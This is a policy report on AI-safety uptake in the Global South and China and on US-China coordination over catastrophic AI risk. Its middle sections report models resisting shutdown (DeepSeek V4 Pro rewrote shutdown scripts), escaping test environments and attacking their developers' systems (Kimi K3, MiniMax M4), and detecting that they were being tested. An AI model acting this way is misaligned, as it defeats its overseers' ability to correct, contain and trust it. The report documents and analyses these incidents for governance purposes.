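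AI Safety South Africa ran a research fellowship in Cape Town on cooperative AI, the study of how AI systems can work together without harmful conflict. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Africa's First Cooperative AI Fellowship Draws to a Successful Close* lists the foundation and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among the funders. According to Manifund's *Fund a Fellow for the Cooperative AI Research Fellowship*, each place cost about $20,500, and the organisers had money for six fellows but hoped for 12 to 15.

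The fellowship's partner, the University of Cape Town, has a broader programme. Its *Research & Innovation Focus* covers gender-based violence, tools to detect disinformation in African languages, and ways to probe African-trained AI for weaknesses. The university is also expanding a shared computing service, which researchers could use to study local harms or loss of control.

Latin America's largest group is the Buenos Aires AI Safety Hub, with about 200 members. It runs courses, weekly workshops where people reproduce recent research, and a six-month scholarship. Its members have published work on monitoring models' reasoning and on improving tests of whether models give help with weapons, but they have no permanent laboratory. Two better-known programmes, Condor Camp in Brazil and a fellowship in Mexico City, have closed. Open Philanthropy's grants for such work in the region total roughly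 $800,000.

Latin American lawmakers have borrowed heavily from the EU's AI Act, but mainly from its rules on high-risk uses. Peru's law and the main bills in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Mexico contain no threshold for training compute and no provision on loss of control. Brazil's bill comes closest to covering frontier models, since it mentions systemic risk and requires reports of serious incidents. Two Brazilian research institutes have proposed an "AI Safety and Opportunities Institute", but it has no legal mandate or budget.

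### What officials respond to

The evidence about which arguments persuade officials is anecdotal. Much of it comes from a roundtable that AI Safety South Africa and ILINA organised in New Delhi in February 2026, transcribed in Digital Watch's *Toward Collective Action* (2026). Thigo supported research on models that go rogue, but did not think African governments should focus on it. "The chances of an AI pressing a nuclear button in Africa, come on," Thigo said, and asked Africans to redefine existential risk around threats to democracy and social harmony.

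An AI that escaped control in California could still harm people in Nairobi. But if the standard argument sounds remote to an official who represents Kenya in the safety institutes' network, it probably sounds even more remote to other officials. Thigo added that many colleagues in government think AI is just ChatGPT and don't think about safety at all.

Chinasa Okolo, an AI policy specialist at the United Nations, argued that better records of AI harms in African countries would help governments write suitable rules. Okolo had searched databases of AI incidents for "Africa" and got results about African Americans. If Okolo is right, a documented case of AI helping local criminals may persuade a ministry more easily than a forecast about superintelligence.

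More hopefully, an organiser in Nigeria reports that researchers and policymakers who learn about catastrophic risk on a course ask why nobody told them sooner. But people who join such a course are probably more open to the subject than most officials. Officials also face little public pressure. At the roundtable, Mark Gaffley of the Global Center on AI Governance described a South African survey in which nearly 75% of respondents knew very little about AI.

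### India and the Global South research network

India announced its AI Safety Institute in January 2025 and planned to divide the work among universities and other partners. It did not discuss loss of control over AI in the announcement. India has not joined the international network of AI safety institutes, although the network's tests have included Hindi and Telugu.

Five research organisations launched the Global South Network for Trustworthy AI in February 2026, during the New Delhi summit. Digital Watch's *Towards a Safer South Launching the Global South AI Safety Research Network* (2026) lists the founders as Digital Futures Lab, a centre at the Indian Institute of Technology Madras, the Global Center on AI Governance, ITS Rio in Brazil and the International Innovation Corps. Urvashi Aneja, the founder of Digital Futures Lab, argued that many countries are unlikely to have their own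 safety institutes soon, and that local groups can find risks that laboratory tests miss.

The network planned five projects for its first year:

- tests of AI in several languages
- a classification of gender-related harms, to improve incident reporting
- guidance for governments that buy AI
- better evaluation methods, with a study of effects on jobs
- an assessment of whether AI tools meet the needs of doctors and other health workers

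None of these is mainly about catastrophic risk. Abhishek Singh of the government's IndiaAI Mission mentioned the dangers of frontier models at the launch and referred to Bengio's scientific report. But he said identifying risks was not enough and countries needed tools to measure and address them. His example was language, since India has 22 official languages while most tests are in English.

Language tests could help with catastrophic risk too, because safeguards are weaker outside English, as *Bridging the Multilingual Safety Divide* (Banerjee, Hazra and Mukherjee, 2026) also documents. The network could add questions about biological weapons and cyberattacks to tests it already plans to build.

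India's government had more influence over frontier companies during the summit than most governments ever have. The two voluntary commitments companies made there, on usage data and multilingual testing, fit India's long-standing interest in access and inclusion. Neither commitment required companies to look for signs that people might lose control of a model.

### Southeast Asia

Singapore is far ahead of its neighbours in testing, though it is usually considered too rich to be part of the Global South. Adan and colleagues show that Singapore ran all the models on its own platform in the network's second joint test and wrote the guide for judging the answers. Indonesia signed the ministers' statement in Seoul and nominated an adviser to Bengio's report, and researchers in the Philippines have advised lawmakers on an AI bill. These are signs of attention, but neither country has a body known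 for testing frontier models.

### Leverage and adoption

A government can influence frontier AI if companies need its computing sites, customers or skilled workers, or if its vote matters in international negotiations. India has some of each. Brazil has a large market and long experience of brokering agreements between bigger powers. Kenya has a seat among the safety institutes and a large digital workforce, but companies can move the work elsewhere.

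Most African countries have much less to bargain with. *Toward an African Agenda for AI Safety* puts the continent's share of the world's supercomputers at under 1% and of its data centres at about 2%. Africa's strongest asset is its votes at the United Nations, where African states make up more than a quarter of the members. They could use those votes to support testing or warning systems, although General Assembly resolutions cannot compel an AI company to change a model.

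Governments could influence developers more directly through public purchasing. A ministry could refuse to buy a model unless the developer published tests for dangerous capabilities in local languages. A small country would have little effect alone, but several could agree on the same conditions.

| Region | Main leverage | Adoption of concern about catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|
| Africa | Votes at the United Nations; Kenya's seat in the network | Attention among specialists but little among governments; Kenya has organisation for AI safety in general |
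| Latin America | Brazil's market and diplomacy; votes | Attention among small groups; no operating safety institute |
| India | Computing sites, customers, skilled workers and votes | Some official attention; organisation for AI safety in general |
| Southeast Asia | Singapore's testing expertise | Organisation in Singapore that could cover catastrophic risk; some attention elsewhere |

None of the laws or bills described here clearly requires developers to prevent loss of control. Weak bargaining power helps explain why small countries haven't tried to impose such a requirement, but it doesn't explain India's choices. India had leading AI companies at its own summit and asked them for help with other problems.

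## Did the concern change what Chinese AI developers do?

A government has more influence over AI companies on its own territory than over those abroad, and several leading developers are based in China. Their conduct is also the best evidence of whether Chinese concern about catastrophe is sincere, because tests cost money and a company that holds back a strong model may lose customers to a rival. Until late 2025, Chinese developers had signed promises but published little evidence of keeping them. In the second half of 2026, several restricted or delayed their strongest models, although worry about catastrophe wasn't the only possible reason.

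### The pledges of 2024 and 2025

In December 2024, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Tencent, signed safety commitments. An industry alliance within the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), the industry ministry's research body, organised them. According to AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, the commitments closely follow those companies made at the Seoul summit seven months earlier.

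Companies renewed the pledge in July 2025 under the China AI Safety and Development Association, with slightly more emphasis on international cooperation and frontier risks. DeepSeek was not among them, but Chow, in *DeepSeek evaluates AI models for ‘frontier risks’, source says*, reported that the company had run tests for such risks without announcing it. The report relied on one unnamed source, and nobody outside the company could check what DeepSeek had tested or found.

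Chinese companies may have had commercial and political reasons to keep such results private. Digitimes cites experts who think Beijing's alertness to AI threats makes companies discreet, since bad results could damage confidence in the market. Sarah Sun of the AI Governance Exchange, a non-profit in Singapore, pointed out that American companies publish risk assessments partly to help them raise money.

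Three Chinese companies, Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, had also signed the Seoul commitments. As of October 2025 none had fulfilled them, according to AI Frontiers, which called compliance elsewhere "patchy". *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, a comparison by METR, an American non-profit that tests AI models, covers 12 companies with published policies. All 12 are among the 17 signatories from outside China. The comparison doesn't cover the other five, which are IBM, Inflection AI, Mistral, Samsung and the Technology Innovation Institute, though Mistral has since taken on similar duties under the EU's Code of Practice.

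A published policy doesn't guarantee restraint either. Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026) found in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* that companies' thresholds differ so much that outsiders struggle to tell whether a model has crossed one. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praised OpenAI's outside testing but recommended ending its leaders' power to override the company's safety advisory group. Western developers were therefore clearly more open than Chinese ones in 2025, but it is harder to say how much more cautious they were.

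### Yellow lines and red lines

China's most detailed plan for handling dangerous models came from a state-backed laboratory. In July 2025 Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI published a Frontier AI Risk Management Framework with two kinds of threshold. A red line marks a danger that they consider intolerable, and a yellow line gives early warning that a model is approaching it. A test result puts the model in one of three zones:

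- Green: the developer can release the model in the normal way and keep monitoring it.
- Yellow: the developer needs stronger safeguards and tighter control over who uses the model.
- Red: the developer should suspend work on the model, its release, or both.

The laboratory tested Chinese and foreign models for seven kinds of danger. Four involve loss of control: AI research that escapes supervision, strategic deception, self-replication, and collusion between AI systems. The other three are cyberattacks, help with biological or chemical weapons, and manipulation of people.

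No model crossed a red line. None crossed the yellow line for cyberattacks or unsupervised AI research, but most crossed it for manipulation, and a few reasoning models did for self-replication or deception. For biological and chemical weapons, the testers could not rule out that most models were in the yellow zone. The results are for models from mid-2025, so they are weak evidence about current ones.

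The methods drew on foreign work. AI Frontiers notes that the laboratory used Inspect, test software from Britain's AI Security Institute, and that Chinese researchers had previously done little work on strategic deception or weapons risks. The guiding principle, however, was the laboratory's own "AI-45° Law", which holds that safety should improve as fast as capability, so that a graph of one against the other rises at 45 degrees.

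### What Concordia AI's monitoring found

The framework was voluntary, so it could not show how developers behaved over time. In late 2025 Concordia AI began tracking this on a public platform. It covers 15 leading developers in China and abroad, and four kinds of risk: cyberattacks, biological weapons, chemical weapons and loss of control.

Each model gets a capability score, from tests of dangerous knowledge and skills, and a safety score, from tests such as how often it refuses harmful requests. Concordia combines the two scores into a risk index. Two models that do equally well on tests of pathogen knowledge can therefore have different indices if one refuses harmful requests more often.

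In the first report, the highest index of any model had risen over the previous year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyberattacks and 17% for chemical risks. Safeguards were often weak. Only 40% of models refused more than four-fifths of one set of harmful biology questions, and 35% refused fewer than half.

The differences between companies did not follow national lines. The risk indices for OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude models stayed low throughout. Those for DeepSeek, MiniMax and Alibaba's Qwen rose and then fell for cyberattacks and for biological and chemical weapons. The index for Tencent's Hunyuan rose steeply for biological risk, and the index for Grok, from the American company xAI, rose sharply for loss of control.

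In May 2026 Concordia AI reported that safeguards against misuse were improving across the industry, but that safety related to loss of control had stagnated. In July it launched version 2.0 of the platform and found that risk indices had risen severalfold and that multiple models had crossed a key threshold. Changes in the tests between versions could explain part of the rise. A developer whose model crosses one of Concordia's thresholds has no legal duty to respond.

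### DeepSeek opens its model to outside testers

By late 2026 DeepSeek had become much more open about its tests. It paid Concordia AI to examine the 13 August version of V4 Pro and gave up any right to edit or veto the findings. Concordia's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) found the model less dangerous than the best open and closed models in all five areas tested. The model could help people find and exploit software flaws, but could not carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself.

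The shutdown result was more worrying. The model rewrote shutdown scripts to avoid being switched off in 40% of relevant cases without extra guardrails and 12% with them. The testers urged caution about these figures because the model often showed signs of detecting that it was in a test.

Guardrails matter especially for DeepSeek because it publishes its models' weights, which anyone can download and run. The guardrails stay on the company's servers, so they don't protect downloaded copies. Deliberate attempts to get around the model's safeguards lowered its safety scores by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100, and guardrails recovered between 18 and 47 of those points.

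DeepSeek released a policy that addresses this problem on 3 December, a week after Concordia published its assessment. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) describes three levels, which the company assigns separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control.

| Level | How dangerous the model is in that area | What DeepSeek must do before it publishes the weights |
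|---|---|---|
| L1 | Less capable than the strongest open model | Pass the ordinary safety assessment |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open model, but behind the leading closed ones | Compare the risks with red lines, add safeguards and get approval from an ethics committee |
| L3 | At least equal to the leading closed models | Also show, in written internal records, a sufficient safety margin below the red lines |

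DeepSeek will test every model without its guardrails before publishing the weights. If it finds the risks unacceptable, it will not release the model. According to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026), the staff who test a model must also be independent of those who manage its release.

The policy's main weakness is that its levels depend on what other companies have released. If a competitor publishes a more dangerous open model, DeepSeek's next model could drop from L2 to L1 without becoming any safer. There is a reasonable argument for this in the case of misuse, since a terrorist who can already download a stronger model gains little from a weaker one. The argument is weaker for loss of control, because every additional system that resists shutdown might escape.

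Outsiders will also have trouble checking DeepSeek's decisions. ChinaTechNews notes that the company relies on expert judgment instead of numerical limits and hasn't promised to publish its full analyses of safety margins. The ethics committee will consist of DeepSeek's own staff, including management and product teams, and will bring in outside experts only when necessary. Liu (2026), in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核* ("DeepSeek publishes AI risk policy; open release of its strongest models faces stricter review"), doubts that companies will always keep their own rules when safety conflicts with profit.

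Still, the policy is the best evidence so far that the imported concern has reached a Chinese company's working procedures. Its red-line categories come from the second version of the Shanghai framework. But its four risk areas nearly match those in the EU's Code of Practice, and its title uses the EU's term "systemic risk", so DeepSeek may also have had European regulators in mind.

### Incidents and withheld models

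Chinese companies also had more reason to worry in 2026 because of how their own systems behaved. *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (Thorbecke, 2026) reports, citing the American company Frontier Security, that Moonshot's Kimi K3 exploited a loophole in a closed environment during a cybersecurity test. This may be the same escape that The Straits Times reported as happening at Britain's institute. Thorbecke also mentions a recent DeepSeek paper, co-written by the company's founder, Liang Wenfeng, which warned that the behaviour of AI agents can be "untrustworthy".

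MiniMax reported more serious abilities in M4, its new flagship, according to *Chinese AI firms strengthen security measures, including delaying release of parameters*, a December article in the state-run Global Times (Ma, 2026). The company said M4 had broken published encryption schemes that nobody was known to have broken before. The model had also combined software flaws to get out of its test environment and attack MiniMax's own systems, and the company strengthened its defences as a result.

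Xu Zhijun of Huawei responded to the gap between Chinese and American models by suggesting that Chinese developers "may need to speed up their pace" until they could feel the risks too. They may reach that point soon. Lawfare cites a joint American and British evaluation that put Kimi K3 about six months behind the American frontier.

Several companies have restricted the release or use of their models. Zhipu released GLM-5.3 in stages in September, and in October Moonshot curbed Kimi's use for cyberattacks, according to Concordia AI. MiniMax left some of M4's abilities out of the public version and plans to offer them only to approved research institutions in China.

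National security could explain some of this. The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China's top AI models* (2026) reported in July that officials had discussed export limits with Alibaba, ByteDance and Zhipu (now Z.ai). By late October, new export controls had followed. MiniMax's preference for domestic institutions fits a national security motive at least as well as a fear of misuse. DeepSeek's policy fits that motive less well, because a company that only wanted to keep technology from foreigners would not need to test whether its models manipulate people or resist shutdown.

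### What companies do when a rule is binding

Chinese developers respond much faster when regulators require something. In the summer of 2026, Alibaba took its Qwen chatbot's agent features offline until it could comply with new rules on AI services that imitate people. Trivium China's *ByteDance joins Ali in pulling AI agents offline* (2026) reported that ByteDance then did the same with Doubao. No known Chinese rule on catastrophic risk has had a similar effect.

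Most of the work required of developers concerns content. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, concluded from the Shanghai laboratory's work that China cares about the same AI safety risks as Anthropic does. In reply, Lingua Sinica's *China Chatbot 26* cites the regulator's political tests. The laboratory does share Anthropic's concerns, but it can't stop developers from launching a model.

CAICT tests for both kinds of danger. It examined DeepSeek's R1 with the technology company Ant Group and found that 6% of the model's reasoning touched on sensitive categories, which CAICT called a "new type of content security risk". ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* also describes CAICT's July 2025 assessment of 15 models from DeepSeek, Alibaba and Zhipu for coding. CAICT rated two as high risk and nine as medium risk.

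In February 2026 CAICT added deception, loss of control and misuse in dangerous fields to its main benchmark. But according to Concordia AI, the tests CAICT announced for the first half of the year covered only some of these additions. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that a major state-affiliated think tank ranked loss of control as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. Companies that look to the state for guidance therefore had little reason to make it their top priority.

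A department's name is a poor guide to its work. TechNode's *ByteDance reportedly forms new AI data and safety department* (2026) describes a unit with the same rank as the division that runs Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. The unit's listed work is mostly finding, generating, cleaning and grading training data. This could make models safer, but a company unconcerned about catastrophe would need to do it too.

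### Company tests as part of emergency planning

The 2025 paper on emergency measures for catastrophic AI risk suggested a way to make safety testing compulsory without a new kind of regulation. A developer's tests and safeguards would count as prevention, the first of the four phases of China's emergency planning. Crossing a yellow line could then serve as the warning, if the developer had to report it and officials had a plan to respond.

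Legal scholars have since proposed similar duties. In early 2026 a group at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences outlined changes to its draft AI law. The revised draft would require monitoring, early warning and emergency response for "extreme safety risks" from large models. Developers would have to guard against catastrophes that begin with a technical loss of control, and this duty would also cover AI agents. Scholars at the China University of Political Science and Law also want rules on who is accountable for extreme risks. Concordia AI says it is unclear whether the government will pass a general AI law.

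A legal duty could also cover training and testing, whereas DeepSeek's policy mainly governs release. Liu notes that OpenAI paused some internal training to meet its safety standards, and that Anthropic postponed the start of training for its next model from November to January. Both decisions were voluntary, and no leading Chinese developer is known to have made a similar one. The Chinese government may hesitate to require such delays, since TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) makes promoting AI innovation its first priority.

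## Can governments coordinate on the risks they now share?

A government can make every domestic developer hold back a dangerous model, but the country may then fall behind a rival. How much rivals need to agree on depends on what they want to do together. They can set up a hotline while disagreeing about almost everything else. A joint slowdown makes sense only if both fear great harm and each can see that the other has slowed.

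| Form of cooperation | What each side must believe | What each side must be able to check | Position between the United States and China, early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident hotline | An AI accident could look like an attack | That the caller speaks for the government | Agreed in September |
| Exchange of test methods | The other side's tests might find something its own tests miss | That the same test gives both sides the same result | Officials have discussed sharing information on risks |
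| Red lines | Some uses or abilities are unacceptable, whoever has them | Whether anyone has crossed the line | American officials report one, on military decisions |
| Verified limits | Models above some level are dangerous enough to justify inspections | Chips, electricity and what the chips are computing | No agreement |
| Joint slowdown | Catastrophe is likely enough to outweigh the prize for winning | All of the above, and that no secret project exists | An American company head proposed it; Beijing reacted with hostility |

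### From Beijing to Shenzhen

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI in May 2024 but reached no substantive agreement, according to Geopolitechs' *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit*. The next talks took more than two years to arrange. When Donald Trump visited Beijing in May 2026, he and Xi Jinping agreed to hold a dialogue on AI between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) quotes a prediction that a first meeting would at most settle basic terms, such as what counts as a frontier model.

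In September, China and the United States discussed AI alongside their trade consultations, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026). Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials meeting in New York discussed sharing information on AI risks and giving early warning of threats.

Xi then made a state visit to the United States from 23 to 25 September. The White House published its account of the results as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes that account's passage on AI. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published its own account, *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026).

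| Subject | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" | "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" |
| Purpose | Exchange views on risks and benefits | The same |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Hotline | A channel for "SI incidents" | A channel for "AI incidents" |

The difference in names probably isn't important. Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI of every kind, so the American title doesn't show that officials agreed to discuss machines far cleverer than people. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that, according to the White House, both leaders had agreed on the term, but the Chinese account uses "AI" throughout.

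The American and Chinese accounts of the leaders' next meeting, in Shenzhen on 19 November, differ in substance. Trump said afterwards that he and Xi had agreed to work out joint safety measures for AI, according to the Russian state agency RIA Novosti's *Трамп сообщил о договоренности с Си Цзиньпином о мерах безопасности в ИИ* (2026) ("Trump reports agreement with Xi Jinping on AI safety measures"). His treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, also described an agreement on military AI. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to coordinate against AI's safety risks and keep AI under human control. But the Chinese account does not mention an agreement on joint measures or military AI, or the dialogue round planned for that month. Because only Washington has announced these agreements, it will be hard to hold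 Beijing to them.

In Shenzhen, Trump also rejected global regulation of AI (Euronews, *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation*, 2026). He may see no contradiction, since a deal between two leaders would leave him free to refuse rules written by everyone else. He had done much the same in September, when *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that officials were discussing guardrails that Trump rejected in public.

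### The incident hotline

A hotline can work even between governments that regard each other as the main danger. If an AI agent escaped from a laboratory in Hangzhou and broke into an American power company, the Americans would see an intrusion from China and might retaliate before learning that nobody had ordered it. A document from Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy warns that people could easily mistake such incidents for deliberate escalation. The scenario became easier to imagine after an OpenAI agent hacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

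The Chinese account of the September agreement doesn't specify what counts as an incident, who answers the line or how quickly. These details will determine whether anyone uses the line. A government that calls may have to admit that one of its companies lost control of a model, and perhaps reveal an ability it would rather keep secret. If officials can treat an escape as the company's private problem, they will be tempted not to call.

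The government that receives the call also has to decide whether to believe it, because a state that had ordered an attack could claim it was an accident. A good call would therefore include evidence the other side can check, such as the addresses of the computers the agent was using, along with help in blocking the agent.

Kelly, Mishra and Murphy argue in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that Washington and Beijing need to get into the habit of talking before an emergency occurs. Drills would help build that habit and quickly show whether anyone answers a call. Separately, the two militaries have agreed to conclude a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. None of this would stop a runaway system. Leia Wang of the Carnegie Endowment cautions in *Does China agrees with US AI safety fears?* (The News International, 2026) that neither government appears ready for a real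 loss of control.

### Test methods and the Singapore Consensus

Governments can exchange test methods only if each accepts that its own testers could miss a danger. Some Chinese specialists already favour this kind of limited cooperation. Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, argues that the two countries should cooperate in practical ways while they compete. Teng, an expert quoted by China Daily (2026), lists safety testing of models among shared concerns and calls cooperation "responsible self-protection".

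Testers in different countries can check a method by running it on the same model and comparing scores. This is easier for American testers because they can download leading Chinese models such as DeepSeek's, while the best American models are closed. Chinese testers would need special access to check an American result, and the US government has little reason to grant it while restricting China's access to advanced chips.

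Some testing methods, such as those for getting a model to help with weapons, are too dangerous to share. A developer who knows the exact test can also train a model to pass it. Tests for resistance to shutdown would be easier to share first because they reveal less about how to cause harm.

Scientists from both countries have already agreed on much of what needs study. The Singapore Consensus, first drawn up after a conference in April 2025, lists priorities for AI safety research. Its planning committee included Xue Lan and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua as well as Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Max Tegmark. The document divides the research into measuring a system's risks, building systems that people can trust, and monitoring and correcting them once they are in use. Safeguards at each stage are meant to catch failures at the others.

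The consensus also identifies research that rivals can share without weakening their own position much, such as ways to verify claims about a model. Competing aircraft makers have a similar reason to share safety information, because a crash harms confidence in all of them.

The agreement covers technical research and leaves policy to governments. It lists unsolved problems, so it offers officials few methods they could rely on in a treaty. It also doesn't show that scientists agree about the level of risk, since two of them can support more study of shutdown even if one expects a catastrophe within five years and the other expects none.

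### Red lines

A red line requires agreement that some act is unacceptable whoever commits it. Trump and Xi may have reached such an agreement in Shenzhen. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Bessent describes it as a rule that neither side should launch a major military operation "without a human being involved". Xi and President Biden agreed in November 2024 that people should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons, so the new rule would extend human control to decisions about other military forces.

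The rule would be open to interpretation and hard to verify. The two sides could disagree about whether a cyberattack on a port is a "major" operation. A human could count as "involved" after glancing at a machine's plan for ten seconds and approving it. An outsider who sees a missile launch can't tell whether a person or a program gave the order, so neither government could prove that the other had broken the rule. It may still be useful, because officers on each side could cite it when they argue against handing a decision to a machine.

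Red lines on a model's abilities are easier to test. The scientists who met in Beijing in March 2024 proposed one against systems that copy or improve themselves without human approval. A tester with access to the model can tell it to copy itself and record how far it gets. Getting access is difficult because the most dangerous model in either country is probably one that its developer has not released.

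The two governments probably agree enough about the risks to settle on a few such red lines. Official Chinese documents now warn of AI that escapes human control, and no government gains by letting its own models escape. But a red line needs a consequence for crossing it, such as suspending work on the model, and neither government has publicly accepted one.

### Limits that someone can verify

A limit on training is easier to check from outside than a limit on abilities, because training a large model takes thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. An inspector who knows how many chips a site has can work out the most computing it could have done:

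total operations = number of chips × operations per second × share of capacity used × seconds

Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip that Bessent said China could buy under licence. Each one can perform about 10¹⁵ operations per second at the precision developers often use for training. At 40% of capacity, 10,000 of them would perform 4 × 10¹⁸ operations per second and reach the EU AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ operations in about 29 days.

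This gives an upper bound, but it doesn't show what the chips were doing, because the same machines can train a new model or answer customers' questions. To tell the difference, inspectors would need records of the work, devices that monitor the chips, or people inside the building. Each would bring a foreign government close to a company's most valuable secrets. A developer could also split a training run between several sites, or use better methods to build an equally dangerous model with less computing.

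The United States already restricts China's access to computing power, but not its own. In the week of the Shenzhen meeting, the Commerce Department tightened controls on advanced chips, including those in overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. Inspections inside the two countries would not be enough, because either side could train a model on rented machines in a third. Bessent also said that China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own supply. As it succeeds, American sales records will become a less reliable measure of how many chips China has.

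Both governments would accept inspections under these conditions only if they feared an uncontrolled model more than espionage. Neither has published anything in 2026 that suggests it does.

### The proposal for a joint slowdown

In September 2026, Amodei proposed a "worldwide pacing of the frontier", which he acknowledged would require cooperation with China. He also wanted to keep democracies' lead over autocracies in AI "as large as possible". Lian Jye Su of the research firm Omdia told reporters that China was "definitely not receptive" to a pause shaped by American companies. China's foreign ministry warned that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would disrupt global AI governance.

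Despite the ministry's hostile reply, Beijing may have taken some of the dangers Amodei had in mind seriously. Version 3.0 of China's AI safety framework, which came out the same month, covers AI that improves itself. Gabriel Wagner, a researcher who follows Chinese policy, saw more common ground than people might assume. The two sides disagreed mainly about who would be ahead when everyone slowed down.

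If both countries delay each new model by the same number of months, the United States keeps its lead, whereas a common ceiling would allow China to catch up. Amodei's stated aim points to equal delays. China's foreign minister, Wang Yi, effectively ruled these out when he said that Beijing's definition of fairness in its relations with Washington includes "not seeking unilateral absolute advantage", according to Xinhua's *Xi's state visit leads to new progress in constructive China-U.S. relationship* (2026). Bessent, however, says American laboratories must keep their lead as the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models.

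A simple calculation shows how much belief a slowdown needs. Suppose a government trusts its rival to keep the agreement. By secretly racing ahead it would gain an advantage worth G, but it would also raise the chance of a catastrophe by p. If the catastrophe would cost it C, keeping the agreement is better when

p × C > G

If it expects the rival to cheat, its own restraint reduces the danger by a smaller amount, q, and it pays a price, L, for falling behind. Restraint is then better only when

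q × C > L

Persuading leaders that the danger is real raises their estimate of p, but a government that expects others to cheat still has to use the second test, where q may be close to zero. Reliable inspections let it use the first test. A slowdown therefore needs leaders to be convinced of the danger and inspections to be reliable, while a hotline can save lives even if p is tiny.

By this standard, neither government was close in September. Trump had just called fears of extinction from AI a "hoax", so his estimate of p was apparently near zero. Judging by the *Qiushi* essay and Xi's speech in Shanghai, Beijing's estimate was probably higher, but Beijing also saw more to lose, since AI is central to its latest five-year plan. Each government might have gone further if the other had moved first, but neither had good reason to expect that.

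### The United Nations and China's proposed organisation

Countries without frontier AI developers also have a stake in how governments coordinate on AI risks. In August 2025, the United Nations General Assembly created two bodies that give these countries some part in that coordination. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 members, who serve as individuals and assess evidence without recommending policies. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance lets governments discuss the panel's findings.

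This arrangement doesn't require governments to agree on much, because nobody has to act on what the panel reports. Its main use is to give officials in Nairobi or Jakarta evidence that neither Washington nor Beijing controls. Both bodies deal only with civil uses of AI, so they can't take up the military rule that Bessent described. They also have no power to inspect laboratories, and are unlikely to gain it soon because the American government opposes global regulation.

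In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, called for a World AI Cooperation Organization, and the government suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. On a generous reading, Beijing is filling a gap, because poorer countries want access to models, computing power and training, and other rich countries have offered them little. An organisation that provided this access could also teach officials to test models and report incidents.

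Sceptics think Beijing is using AI diplomacy to gain influence, because countries that build their public services on Chinese models will tend to adopt Chinese standards and support China in international votes. Some Chinese commentators also describe the diplomacy as part of a contest. Asia Times reports that China formed AI partnerships with 28 countries, mainly in the Global South, at its Shanghai conference in July 2026. Chinese state media and commentators suggested that Washington sought talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand, and cited the partnerships as a reason.

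Both readings can be right, since a country can gain influence by offering something useful, as American governments have often done. For catastrophic risk, it matters more whether the organisation would ever act against a Chinese company's interests. If members could insist that a Chinese model be tested for whether it helps users develop biological weapons before they accepted it, the organisation would reduce the danger whatever Beijing's motives were. If it offered only training and access, it might spread powerful models faster than the ability to control them.

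### China's experience with climate change

Foreign pressure failed to change China's climate policy, but the policy later changed anyway. *How China became climate-pilled* (Chan, 2026) argues that China's history with climate change shows how its leaders might come to take large-scale AI risks more seriously.

China was a founding member of the UN's climate science panel in 1988, but for years it resisted binding limits on emissions. Its factories grew so fast in the 1980s and 1990s that peak demand for electricity often exceeded supply by 10 to 20%. Chinese negotiators argued that rich countries had caused most of the problem and should pay more to solve it. Some commentators alleged a "low-carbon conspiracy" to hold China back, much as the Global Times later called Amodei's warnings part of a Cold War script.

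Chan places the turning point in the mid-2000s. Twelve government agencies spent four years studying how a warmer climate would affect China. Their *National Assessment Report on Climate Change*, published in 2006, found that worsening droughts and other effects were already threatening the country's ecosystems and food supply. This gave officials a reason to act that did not come from foreigners. In 2011 clean technology became a core part of the five-year plan, and public denial of climate change faded, possibly in part because of censorship.

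Energy security also gave China a reason to invest in solar panels and electric cars, because it imports so much oil and gas. Chan replies that this can't explain the effort to move away from coal, which China has in abundance. That is a fair point, although burning less coal also cleans the air in Chinese cities. The timing raises another doubt, since President Hu Jintao was still insisting in 2007, a year after the assessment, that developed countries should cut emissions first. The study may have changed China's domestic policy well before it changed the country's international commitments.

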